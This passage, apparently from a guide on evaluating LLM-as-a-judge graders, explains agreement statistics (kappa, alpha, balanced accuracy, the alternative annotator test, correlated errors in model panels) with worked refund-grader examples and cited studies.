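Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are all 1, although the grader never gives the same score as the people. Three of the 16 possible pairings of a human score with a grader score match, so chance agreement is 3/16. Observed agreement is zero, which makes unweighted kappa −0.23. Each grader score is one point from the human score, so the observed penalty is 1 with either linear or quadratic weights. The penalty expected by chance is the average across the 16 pairings, which is 1.5 for distance and 3.5 for squared distance. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33 with linear weights and 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71 with quadratic weights, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the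 weights are given too.

The constant error cancels out when the shop compares two assistants, but it matters if the shop sends every reply scoring below 3 to a person. The shop should then send replies 1 and 2, but using this grader's scores, it would miss reply 2.

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) used both correlation and kappa to compare 54 graders with people. Three people and each grader scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well they matched a reference answer. Thirty-six graders had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average score, but only 27 of them also passed a test based on kappa. To pass, a grader's kappa with the people could be no more than one standard deviation below the people's average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. GPT-4o, for example, had a correlation of 0.818 but failed the kappa test with a score of 0.728.

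Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is insufficient, giving the example of a grader that scores 0.3 points too low throughout. The formulas support that conclusion, but the drop from 36 to 27 graders is weaker evidence, because the kappa test may simply have been harder to pass. The three graders with the highest correlations also had the three highest kappas, so the two statistics mostly agreed on the best graders. The cut-off was also partly arbitrary. Han and colleagues recalculated the human baseline for each grader, so one grader passed with a kappa of 0.753 and another failed with 0.754.

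Comparing average scores can hide even more disagreement than a correlation does. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and a grader, GPT-5.4, scored its answers from 0 to 2 for groundedness, meaning whether the bot's source documents supported them. The averages were close, at 1.632 for the people and 1.667 for the grader, but the grader matched the people's median score on just 28 of 39 answers, and the linear-weighted kappa was 0.40. The averages were close because scores that were too high largely cancelled out scores that were too low.

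A vague rubric probably doesn't explain the low kappa, since the three people gave the same groundedness score to about 90% of the answers. Kappa was low partly because most scores were 2, which raises chance agreement. Even so, the grader gave a different score on more than a quarter of the answers, so its scores for individual answers were much less reliable than its average suggested. For correctness, the averages differed by 0.202 and kappa was only 0.144.

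Even weighted kappa can be low when raters mostly agree, if one category dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports that one set of ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, with both linear and quadratic weights, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. On another measure in the same study, where the values were well spread, linear-weighted kappa was 0.91.

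### Several labellers and missing labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more, but every reply must have the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows for gaps:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla label five replies between them:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
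|---|---|---|---|
| **Reply 1** | pass | pass | pass |
| **Reply 2** | pass | pass | – |
| **Reply 3** | fail | fail | pass |
| **Reply 4** | fail | – | fail |
| **Reply 5** | pass | – | – |

Reply 5 is left out because it has only one label, so there is nothing to compare it with. The other four replies have ten labels, six passes and four fails. The only disagreement is on reply 3, where two of the three possible pairs of labels differ. Reply 3 has three of the ten labels, so the observed disagreement is 3/10 × 2/3 = 0.20. Two labels drawn at random from the ten would differ with probability 2 × 6 × 4 / (10 × 9) = 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.53, or about 0.63.

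With two raters and no missing ratings, alpha is usually close to kappa, and on the shop's 200 replies it is also 0.51. For ratings on a scale, ordinal alpha treats nearby scores as smaller disagreements. For example, the three people who scored JAMN Bot's answers for correctness had an ordinal alpha of 0.687 but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.519. Farinas and colleagues explain that Fleiss' kappa gives no partial credit for nearby scores, and their raters often split between 1 and 2.

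The shop should calculate the grader's agreement with each person separately, rather than add the grader as a fourth rater and report one alpha for the whole group. Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, a guide from a company that sells evaluation software, warns against the single alpha because it describes the mixed group and not the grader. If three people agreed perfectly on the 200 replies and the fourth rater was the program that passes everything, alpha would still be 0.61.

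### Verbal labels and unnamed thresholds

Many papers translate kappa into words with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (1977). A stricter scale by McHugh, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes, gives lower labels to the same values:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0** | Poor | None |
| **0 to 0.20** | Slight | None |
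| **0.21 to about 0.40** | Fair | Minimal |
| **About 0.40 to 0.60** | Moderate | Weak |
| **About 0.60 to 0.80** | Substantial | Moderate |
| **About 0.80 to 0.90** | Almost perfect | Strong |
| **Above 0.90** | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

The refund grader's kappa of 0.51 is "moderate" on one scale and "weak" on the other. Neither label follows from the mathematics. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a study of childcare centres, points out that Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions arbitrary.

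*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, advises against such labels for three reasons. The acceptable level of agreement depends on the use, so a heart-rate reading good enough for a recreational runner may not be good enough for a patient. Researchers also apply the labels to statistics they weren't designed for. Finally, a label hides statistical uncertainty. With 200 replies, the 95% interval for the refund grader's kappa runs from about 0.35 to 0.66, which spans "fair" to "substantial".

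The boundaries of the Landis and Koch scale can also turn a trivial difference into a change of label. When Farinas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a second version of JAMN Bot's model, the number of groundedness scores that matched the human scores rose from 28 to 29 out of 39, while kappa fell from 0.400 to 0.389. Using the scale, they described 0.400 as "moderate" and 0.389 as "fair".

A numerical threshold avoids vague words, but it is no clearer if nobody names the statistic. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, the study of machine-written situation reports, had a project plan that required agreement of at least 0.7 with human labels on 100 items. The plan did not specify the kind of agreement. Code written before the labelling applied the threshold to raw agreement, while some notes from the same period referred to kappa, so the study reports both, along with a weighted kappa:

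| Grader | Raw agreement | Kappa | Linear-weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 0.790 | 0.592 | 0.627 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.828 | 0.617 | 0.668 |
| **Qwen3.8 Flash** | 0.856 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 0.910 | 0.799 | 0.806 |

All four graders pass on raw agreement, two pass on weighted kappa, and only Gemini passes on ordinary kappa. The raw-agreement threshold was very easy to meet. Humans gave 72 of the 100 items the same label, so a program that always gave that label would have passed. Qwen's figures also call for caution because it returned no usable verdict on 10 items.

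An agreement threshold has to specify the outputs it covers as well as the statistic it uses. Luna's overall kappa of 0.617 combines 0.76 on professionals' reports with 0.47 on machine-written ones. A team that plans to use Luna on machine-written reports should go by the lower figure. How high the threshold should be depends partly on how well people agree with one another.

### Choosing a statistic for the job

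Kappa and alpha are best suited to comparing people with one another, because neither treats one rater as correct. Once the shop has settled on a human label for every reply, that label becomes the reference, and other statistics are more informative:

| Use | What to report | Refund grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranking systems by pass rate** | Youden's J or balanced accuracy, checked on each system | 0.45 or 0.725 |
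| **Ranking systems by average score** | Rank correlation between the grader's and people's averages for the systems | – |
| **Estimating a pass rate** | Sensitivity and specificity, separately | 0.95 and 0.50 |
| **Catching failures** | Recall and precision for fail verdicts | 0.50 and 0.71 |

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a position paper mostly by researchers at Meta, argues for using J in ranking. A grader with a higher J preserves more of the true difference between two systems' pass rates. J also doesn't depend on the mix of passes and fails or on which verdict counts as positive.

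Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three graders, each of which had to rank five systems. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the best grader 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for raw accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation drew error rates at random, which made half the graders worse than guessing, so the margins may differ for graders that a developer would consider.

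J also doesn't account for noise in the results. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 200 of 1,000 outputs had the behaviour that two graders were looking for. Grader A found 50 of these and raised 20 false alarms. Grader B found 40 and raised no false alarms. A has the higher J (0.225 against 0.20), and Collot and colleagues consider it the better grader.

However, the share of outputs that a grader flags, *q*, also varies by chance, in proportion to √(*q*(1 − *q*)). A flags 7% of outputs and B flags 4%, so B's share varies less. Dividing J by √(*q*(1 − *q*)) gives 0.88 for A and 1.02 for B, so A would need about a third more outputs than B to detect a small difference between two systems whose rates are near 20%. J is a good first guide, but when two graders have similar values of J, the shop should also make this second calculation. Neither calculation helps if the grader's error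 rates differ between the systems it is ranking.

To estimate a pass rate, the shop needs sensitivity and specificity separately. J appears in the formula that corrects a raw pass rate, but it does not determine the correction by itself. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95 has the same J as the refund grader. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, that grader's raw pass rate would be 41%, compared with 86% for the refund grader.

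Macro F1 can also hide that a grader is stricter than humans. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, used it to compare GPT-5.1 with two groups of physicians on 82,500 verdicts about whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups, close to the physicians' average of 0.772 with each other. Yet it marked only 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Without correction, its verdicts would have given the evaluated models considerably lower scores than the physicians' verdicts did.

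To measure how well the grader catches failures, the shop should count a fail as the positive result, as Arize recommends for most cases. Recall is then the share of wrong replies that the grader fails, 20 of 40, which equals the specificity when a pass is the positive result. Precision is the share of its fail verdicts that are right, 20 of 28, or 0.71. An F1 score is ambiguous unless the report names the positive class, since the refund grader's F1 is 0.92 for passes and 0.59 for fails.

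If missing a wrong reply costs more than checking a correct one, the shop can use F2, which gives recall more weight than precision:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall) = 0.53

Precision depends on how common wrong replies are, so the shop has to calculate it from a random sample. Suppose it added to that sample the 60 wrong replies it had found through customer complaints, 45 of which the grader failed. The grader would then have failed 73 replies, 65 of them correctly. Its precision would appear to rise from 0.71 to 0.89, although two in seven of its fail verdicts would still be wrong in daily use.

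## How much agreement is enough

The refund grader's kappa with the human labels is 0.51. To interpret that figure, the shop needs to know how well two people agree. Suppose a second person labels the same 200 replies independently, using the same rubric. If the two people's kappa is 0.85, people can apply the rubric consistently, and the grader is much worse at it than a second person. If their kappa is only 0.55, the grader is nearly as good as a second person, and the shop would gain more from fixing the rubric than from changing the grader.

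Agreement between people shows how far the rubric and the evidence determine the verdict, but not how much damage a wrong verdict does. That damage depends on what the team uses the verdicts for, so no fixed threshold for agreement can account for both.

### Agreement between people as a yardstick

On the refund question, 66% agreement would be poor, since a program that passes every reply reaches 80%. On harder tasks, experts agree with one another only slightly more often than 66% of the time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took them over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and a grader that OpenAI had trained for the task agreed with them 66% of the time.

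The five-point gap is larger than it looks because some agreement occurs by chance. If ties are rare and each piece of work is equally likely to win, two raters would agree half the time by chance. Expert agreement is then 21 points above chance and grader agreement is 16 points above, about three-quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they do not provide its results for every task. OpenAI also built several of the models being compared, and the 66% average cannot show whether the grader favours those models. Anyone using the grader to rank models would need its agreement with experts for each model separately.

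Published results do not give the shop a typical level of agreement to copy. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134 studies that used graders on medical tasks. Researchers who compared a grader with experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied substantially from task to task. They also measured agreement in different ways, including percentage agreement, kappa, correlation and F1, so an average across the studies would be hard to interpret.

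### When matching people is not enough

A grader can agree with people as well as they agree with one another, even on a criterion they cannot apply consistently. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared a grader with clinicians who had chosen between pairs of answers to difficult medical cases. On safety, the grader's kappa with the clinicians was 0.311, and the clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.306. By this standard the grader is as good as a clinician, but two clinicians often disagreed about which answer was safer, so the result is little evidence of whether the grader can recognise an unsafe answer. On the other four criteria, its kappa with clinicians was between 0.574 and 0.606.

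Labellers can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the earlier example, a customer asked about returning a jacket and received the last refund date for a lamp. If every labeller checks the policy and the arithmetic but not which purchase the date belongs to, they will all pass the reply. A grader that makes the same mistake will agree with them. Agreement statistics can't reveal this error, so the shop also rechecks some replies on which everyone agrees.

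A grader's errors may do more harm than a person's, even when both have the same agreement rate. Suppose a person and a grader each match a careful reference on 180 of 200 replies. The person wrongly passes 10 replies and wrongly fails 10, so the person's pass rate is correct. The grader wrongly passes 20, perhaps because it always accepts "about a month", so its pass rate is 10 points too high. Grading more replies would not reduce this error, because the grader would keep making it.

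Finally, a grader that agrees with humans on one set of outputs may not agree with them on another. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated a check of GPT-4.1 as a grader for HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians. On 3,000 examples that physicians had already graded, GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.707 with physicians, compared with 0.681 between physicians. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to grade the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, on 41,180 criteria. They had no clinical expertise and did not have physicians label a sample of the summaries. The HealthBench result makes GPT-4.1 a reasonable choice of grader, but its error rates on Google's summaries could be quite different.

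### When less agreement will do

A grader that is much worse than a second person can still be useful for finding replies that people should read. At the rates in the calibration set, the refund grader would fail 140 of 1,000 replies, and about 100 of those replies would be wrong. A person who read 140 replies chosen at random would find about 28 wrong ones. Reading the replies the grader failed would therefore find more than three times as many, although the grader would pass another 100 wrong replies.

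The same grader may be unacceptable if it decides alone which replies go to customers. Suppose that, of 1,000 draft replies, 800 are correct and 200 are wrong. The grader passes 100 of the wrong ones and fails 40 of the correct ones. A person passes only 10 wrong ones and fails 16 correct ones, but spends two minutes on each reply, which costs $1 at $30 an hour. Failing a correct reply costs $1 in rewriting. If the grader's own running cost is negligible, the totals are:

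| Cost of sending a wrong reply | Grader decides | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **$2** | $240 | $1,036 |
| **$20** | $2,040 | $1,216 |

The grader's agreement with people is the same in both rows. That agreement is good enough when a wrong reply leads to a short follow-up message, but not when it leads to a $20 refund the shop did not owe. The shop could also combine the grader with human review, for example by having people read every reply about an expensive order.

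### Giving the grader and the person the same target

Researchers often measure how well a grader agrees with the average or majority score of several people, then compare that with how well two individuals agree with each other. This favours the grader. Averaging removes some of the slips and personal habits in individual scores, so almost any rater will agree better with an average than with a single person.

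For correlations, the size of the advantage follows from a formula. If *r* is the grader's correlation with a single rater, *r*ₕ is the correlation between two human raters, and the raters' scores have a similar spread, the grader's correlation with the average of *k* raters is

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*ₕ))

Averaging the scores of *k* human raters leaves their covariance with the grader's scores unchanged, but reduces their variance to (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*ₕ) / *k* of a single rater's, where *r*ₕ is the correlation between two raters. The grader therefore correlates more highly with the average than with a single rater, because the same covariance is divided by a smaller standard deviation.

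Suppose a grader's correlation with single raters is 0.418 and the raters' correlation with one another is 0.474. Against the average of three raters, the grader's correlation is 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948), or 0.519. A researcher who compared 0.519 with 0.474 would conclude that the grader does better than people. With the same target for both, it always does worse:

| Target | Grader | Another person |
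|---|---|---|
| **One person** | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| **Average of two people** | 0.487 | 0.552 |
| **Average of three people** | 0.519 | 0.588 |
| **Average of a very large group** | 0.607 | 0.688 |

The last row comes from dividing the first row by √*r*ₕ. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023), a study from ETS, used this method on a question that asked school pupils to describe a picture. Two people's scores had a correlation of 0.823. The automated score had an estimated correlation of 0.993 with the average that a large group of raters would give, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 with a single rater. A grader can therefore agree with a person better than another person does. This program did so because it had learned the raters' shared standard and added almost no random error.

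Pass-or-fail verdicts have the same problem. Suppose half of all replies deserve to pass, and every person and the grader give the right verdict 90% of the time, with independent errors. They are equally good, but their agreement depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| **One person with another** | 82% |
| **The grader with the majority of three people** | 88% |
| **One person with a majority that includes that person** | 91% |

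The last comparison favours the person, who helped to decide the majority. A fair comparison leaves that person's verdict out of the target.

Hisada and colleagues, who adapted HealthBench for Japan, tested nine graders against adjudicated labels. The graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 on balanced F1, while the two physicians scored 0.756 against each other. As Hisada and colleagues point out, adjudication had removed individual differences of interpretation from the labels used to score the graders. The physicians' score still reflected those differences. If each disputed verdict went to one physician or the other, the average physician matched the final labels on the 75.6% of verdicts where the two had agreed, plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or about 88%. That is higher than any grader's score, but it is biased in the physicians' favour because their own verdicts helped form the final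 labels. The data therefore do not show whether the graders were better than a physician.

The choice of statistic also affects this comparison. Hisada and colleagues measured the average error in the score for a whole consultation, which was 0.235 between physicians. Eight graders had a smaller error, but GPT-6.1-Sol had a larger one, at 0.261.

Zhao and colleagues, who built the Chinese clinical benchmark, made a much fairer comparison. They compared their grader with the majority of three physicians, and each physician with the other two, with a fourth breaking ties. Each rater was in effect compared with a majority of three that excluded that rater. The grader had a macro F1 of 0.930 and the physicians averaged 0.904, so on the whole the grader agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another.

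The benchmark divides a clinical answer into six stages, and the grader did better than the average physician on five of them. It did worse on detecting critical errors, scoring 0.906 against 0.930. The grader's 95% interval for that stage ran from 0.825 to 0.970, so the gap could be due to chance, but grading mistakes matter most at this stage because a model gets no points for an answer that contains a critical error.

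Researchers can also make the target easier by removing difficult cases. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested their grader only on the 576 pairs where every reviewing clinician preferred the same answer, and found a kappa of 0.583 for overall preference. The grader's agreement with clinicians would probably be lower across the full set of pairs.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the fair comparison into a statistical test of whether a grader can replace a human labeller. The test works with two labellers, but Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three, each labelling the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. For example, Anna, Ben and Carla might each label the same 100 refund replies.

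The shop first leaves Anna out. For each reply, it calculates what share of the other people gave the same verdict as Anna, and what share gave the same verdict as the grader. Whichever of the two has the higher share is closer to the rest. With three people and pass-or-fail verdicts, Anna and the grader tie unless exactly one of them agrees with both Ben and Carla. Suppose Anna is closer on 12 replies, the grader on 7, and they tie on 81.

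Ties count in favour of both. The grader is therefore at least as good as Anna on 88% of replies, and Anna is at least as good as the grader on 93%, a difference of 0.05. (For scores on a scale, the test uses the distance from the other people's scores instead of the share that match.)

The test then makes an allowance, ε, for the grader being cheaper than a person. The grader beats Anna if the data show that it is behind her by less than ε. The test statistic is

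*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

where *d* is the difference of 0.05, *s* is its standard deviation across replies, and *n* is the number of replies. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers and 0.1 if they are crowdworkers. With 0.15, *t* is −2.30 and the p-value is 0.012.

The shop repeats this for Ben and Carla:

| Left out | Person closer | Grader closer | p-value, ε = 0.15 | p-value, ε = 0.10 |
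|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | 12 | 7 | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| **Ben** | 12 | 10 | 0.003 | 0.046 |
| **Carla** | 12 | 4 | 0.039 | 0.31 |

Three comparisons give the grader three chances to win by luck, so the test uses a stricter cut-off than the usual 0.05. From smallest to largest, the three p-values have to be below about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. With an ε of 0.15, the grader beats Ben and Anna but not Carla. Its winning rate is two out of three, and it passes because the test requires at least half. With an ε of 0.10, it beats none of them and fails.

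The grader passed the test only because of the allowance. Every person here was closer to the others more often than the grader was, so it is generous to say that the grader "beat" any of them. The test also doesn't distinguish wrong replies marked correct from correct replies marked wrong. The grader contradicted three unanimous people on 12 replies. If all 12 were wrong replies that it marked correct, it would have missed 12 of perhaps 20 wrong replies in the sample. The shop should therefore report sensitivity and specificity as well.

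Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, two of which could not process images. The results with a plain prompt were:

| Dataset | Task | People | ε | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WAX** | Relation between two words | 8 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 2 of 6 |
| **LGBTeen** | Emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 0.20 | 2 of 6 |
| **MT-Bench** | Better of two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
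| **Framing** | How articles present climate change | 4 skilled workers | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| **CEBaB-A** | Opinions in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 5 of 6 |
| **SummEval** | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.20 | 0 of 6 |
| **10K Prompts** | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled workers | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| **CEBaB-S** | Star ratings of restaurants | 10 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 6 of 6 |
| **Lesion** | Features of skin lesions | 6 skilled workers | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
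| **KiloGram** | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

In total, 25 of the 56 combinations passed. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any prompt. Results also varied within the skin lesion dataset, where every model passed on colour features but models struggled with shape.

These models date from 2024, so their pass rates matter less now than how the test behaves. The result depends heavily on ε. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε for four of the models, nearly all of them failed when it was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. A developer could therefore often get the desired answer by choosing ε after seeing the data. The suggested values are also most lenient when the annotators are experts, because experts' time is expensive. But mistakes on expert tasks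 often do serious harm, and Calderon and colleagues accept the harm from mistakes as a reason to choose a different value.

Unequal classes can also distort the result. Human raters gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 was the only model that gave the top score about as often, and the only one that passed on consistency, although its scores on SummEval as a whole had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. The shop would need this version because only a fifth of its replies are wrong.

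A developer could also make the test easier to pass by recruiting poor labellers. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to describe the labellers, report how well they agreed with each other, and use a smaller ε if agreement was low.

The test requires the same people to label the same items, which is often impractical with large groups of crowdworkers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha before and after, repeating this on many random resamples of the items. By default, the grader passes if the data show that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

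Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 49 of those the grader's label raised alpha. If each model used whichever prompt worked best, the number rose to 95, but picking the best prompt on the same data inflates the count. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed most often, on 16 of the 20 datasets with its best prompts. On a set of images with known answers, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

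Models could fail the test whether agreement between people was high or low. On a dataset about loneliness, people had an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a model lowered it to 0.61 at best. On one about persuasion, people had an alpha of only 0.31, and every model still failed. When people agree very little, the test becomes meaningless. In simulations, a grader that answered at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when that alpha is at least 0.2.

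A grader can also pass the test while agreeing poorly with some of the labellers. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the labellers in a dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed in the Latinx group. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the grader shares with the labellers, because the human labels are the only standard.

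### Rules fixed in advance

Testing organisations settled on acceptance rules before language models became common graders. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) gave guidelines for automated scores that complement human ones in high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues report that three of their thresholds are in wide use. They are shown here with the refund grader's results, supposing that two people reach a kappa of 0.85:

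| Requirement | Refund grader |
|---|---|
| **Quadratic-weighted kappa or correlation with people of at least 0.70** | Kappa of 0.51 |
| **Agreement less than 0.10 below that between two people** | 0.34 below |
| **Average score less than 0.15 standard deviations from people's** | 0.15 |

The refund grader clearly fails the first two and narrowly fails the third. Weighted and ordinary kappa are the same here because there are only two possible verdicts. The figure of 0.70 reflects the idea that the automated score should account for about half of the variation in human scores, since 0.70² is 0.49.

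A grader with a correlation of 0.418, where people reach 0.474, satisfies the second rule but not the first. A human rater would fail the first rule too. The first rule is still reasonable for an examination, because a question that trained raters cannot score consistently should not decide anyone's result. But failing it would be a poor reason to reject a grader that only suggests which draft of an advertisement people might prefer.

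Meeting such thresholds does not guarantee an accurate score. Casabianca and colleagues describe a test question on which the automated score had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and an average almost identical to the human raters' average. Yet its squared error in predicting the raters' underlying average score was only 25% lower than if everyone had been given the mean score. Williamson and colleagues' framework also includes evidence beyond agreement, such as whether the scores relate sensibly to independent measures and how they affect different groups of test takers.

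The two medical benchmarks used physicians' agreement as their reference point. Hisada and colleagues ranked nine graders and chose Qwen3.8-27B, which had the highest agreement and could run on their own computers. They used a commercial model as a cross-check. Ranking always produces a winner, even if no candidate is good enough, so it also needs a minimum standard. Zhao and colleagues froze their grading procedure beforehand, so they could not adjust it to improve the results.

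The shop can write its own rule before the final check on held-out labels. If the grader alone will decide which replies go out, the rule might require that two people reach a kappa of at least 0.80 and that the lower end of the 95% interval for specificity is at least 0.75. A grader that caught 85 of 100 wrong replies would meet the second condition, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.91, but the refund grader, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.65, would not. If the grader only selects replies for people to read, the rule could instead require that at least half of its fail verdicts are right. The refund grader would probably meet that condition, since 20 of its 28 fail verdicts were right.

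## Why agreement between models does not replace human labels

Collecting human labels is the slow and expensive part of calibration, so developers look for cheaper evidence that a grader works. For very little money, they can run the refund grader five times or give the same replies to five different models. Even if all the verdicts matched, the shop wouldn't know whether they were right, though it might feel confident in them.

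| What the shop compares | Name | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **One grader's verdicts on the same reply in separate runs** | Self-consistency | How much chance affects the verdict |
| **Different graders' verdicts on the same reply** | Agreement among graders | How much the verdict depends on the choice of model |
| **A grader's verdicts and human labels** | Agreement with people | How often the grader applies the rubric as people do |

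Suppose five graders all reward a confident tone, and the shop gives them ten replies. Five replies firmly state a wrong time limit, such as "You have 60 days to return this", and the other five give the right date but hedge, as in "I think you have until 14 June". Every grader passes the first five and fails the rest on every run. Self-consistency and agreement among the graders are both perfect, but all 50 verdicts in each run are wrong. Five flawless graders would also have agreed perfectly, so the shop could not use agreement to tell the two panels apart, but it could do so with a human label on a single reply.

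### A grader's agreement with itself

In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two small models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. The people agreed closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in all three runs on 97.3% of the answers, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the people's average and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B had a consistency of 92.3% and a correlation of 0.340. A grader can therefore be almost perfectly consistent and still agree poorly with people, although these models are old and small, so their correlations are little guide to how current graders perform.

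A developer can also raise self-consistency without improving the grader by lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 changed its score between two runs on about 2% of news-summary ratings. GPT-6 Luna changed its score on about 25%.

Low self-consistency is more informative, because it limits how well a grader can agree with anyone. If two runs give the same pass-or-fail verdict on 86% of replies, a single run can match fixed human labels on at most about 92% of them. The grader reaches that limit only if it matches the human label with probability 0.924 on every reply, since 0.924² + 0.076² is 0.86. Some graders are much less consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases.

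Taking the majority verdict of several runs reduces this random variation, but it improves accuracy only when the grader is usually right. Suppose the refund grader passes "you have about a month" in 70% of runs. A majority vote over five runs would pass it 84% of the time, making the wrong verdict more common. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) describes this effect in models that check mathematical solutions. On one test with altered solutions, majority voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76.3% to 32.0%.

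### The argument for a panel

Different models may make different mistakes, so if one grader misses a wrong date, the others may catch it and outvote the first. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority becomes more reliable as voters are added, provided that every voter is right more often than not and they err independently.

With five graders that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if at least three of them are:

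| Graders that are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Five** | 0.8⁵ | 32.8% |
| **Four** | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 | 41.0% |
| **Three** | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² | 20.5% |
| **At least three** | | 94.2% |

If the five graders instead make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as any one of them. Real panels fall in between. Suppose every grader misjudges the same 10% of replies, and errors on the rest are independent, with each grader still right on 80% overall. The majority is then right on 89%, and adding more graders could not raise this above 90%.

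The independence assumption matters even more for unanimous verdicts. If the graders' errors are independent, all five are wrong together on 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of replies, and about one unanimous verdict in 1,000 is wrong. If the graders all make the same errors, every verdict is unanimous and one in five is wrong.

The refund grader's main fault is that it passes half of the wrong replies, and a majority vote of similar graders would not fix this even if their errors were independent. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.50. Five such graders with independent errors would pass 99.9% of the correct replies by majority vote, which would raise overall accuracy from 86% to 90%, but they would still catch only half of the wrong ones. Condorcet's condition has to hold for wrong replies separately, meaning that a majority vote catches more of them than a single grader does only if each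 grader catches more than half. If each caught 30%, the majority would catch just 16%.

### Models often make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested the independence assumption directly. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. Kohli measured the correlation between every two models' errors and converted the average correlation, *r*, into a number of effective votes:

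effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of models. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel had 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, effective votes. An unlimited number of equally correlated models would have only 1/0.391, or 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli simulated nine independent models with the same individual error rates, allowing for some items being harder than others, and predicted that such a panel would be right on about 94%. When all nine real models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

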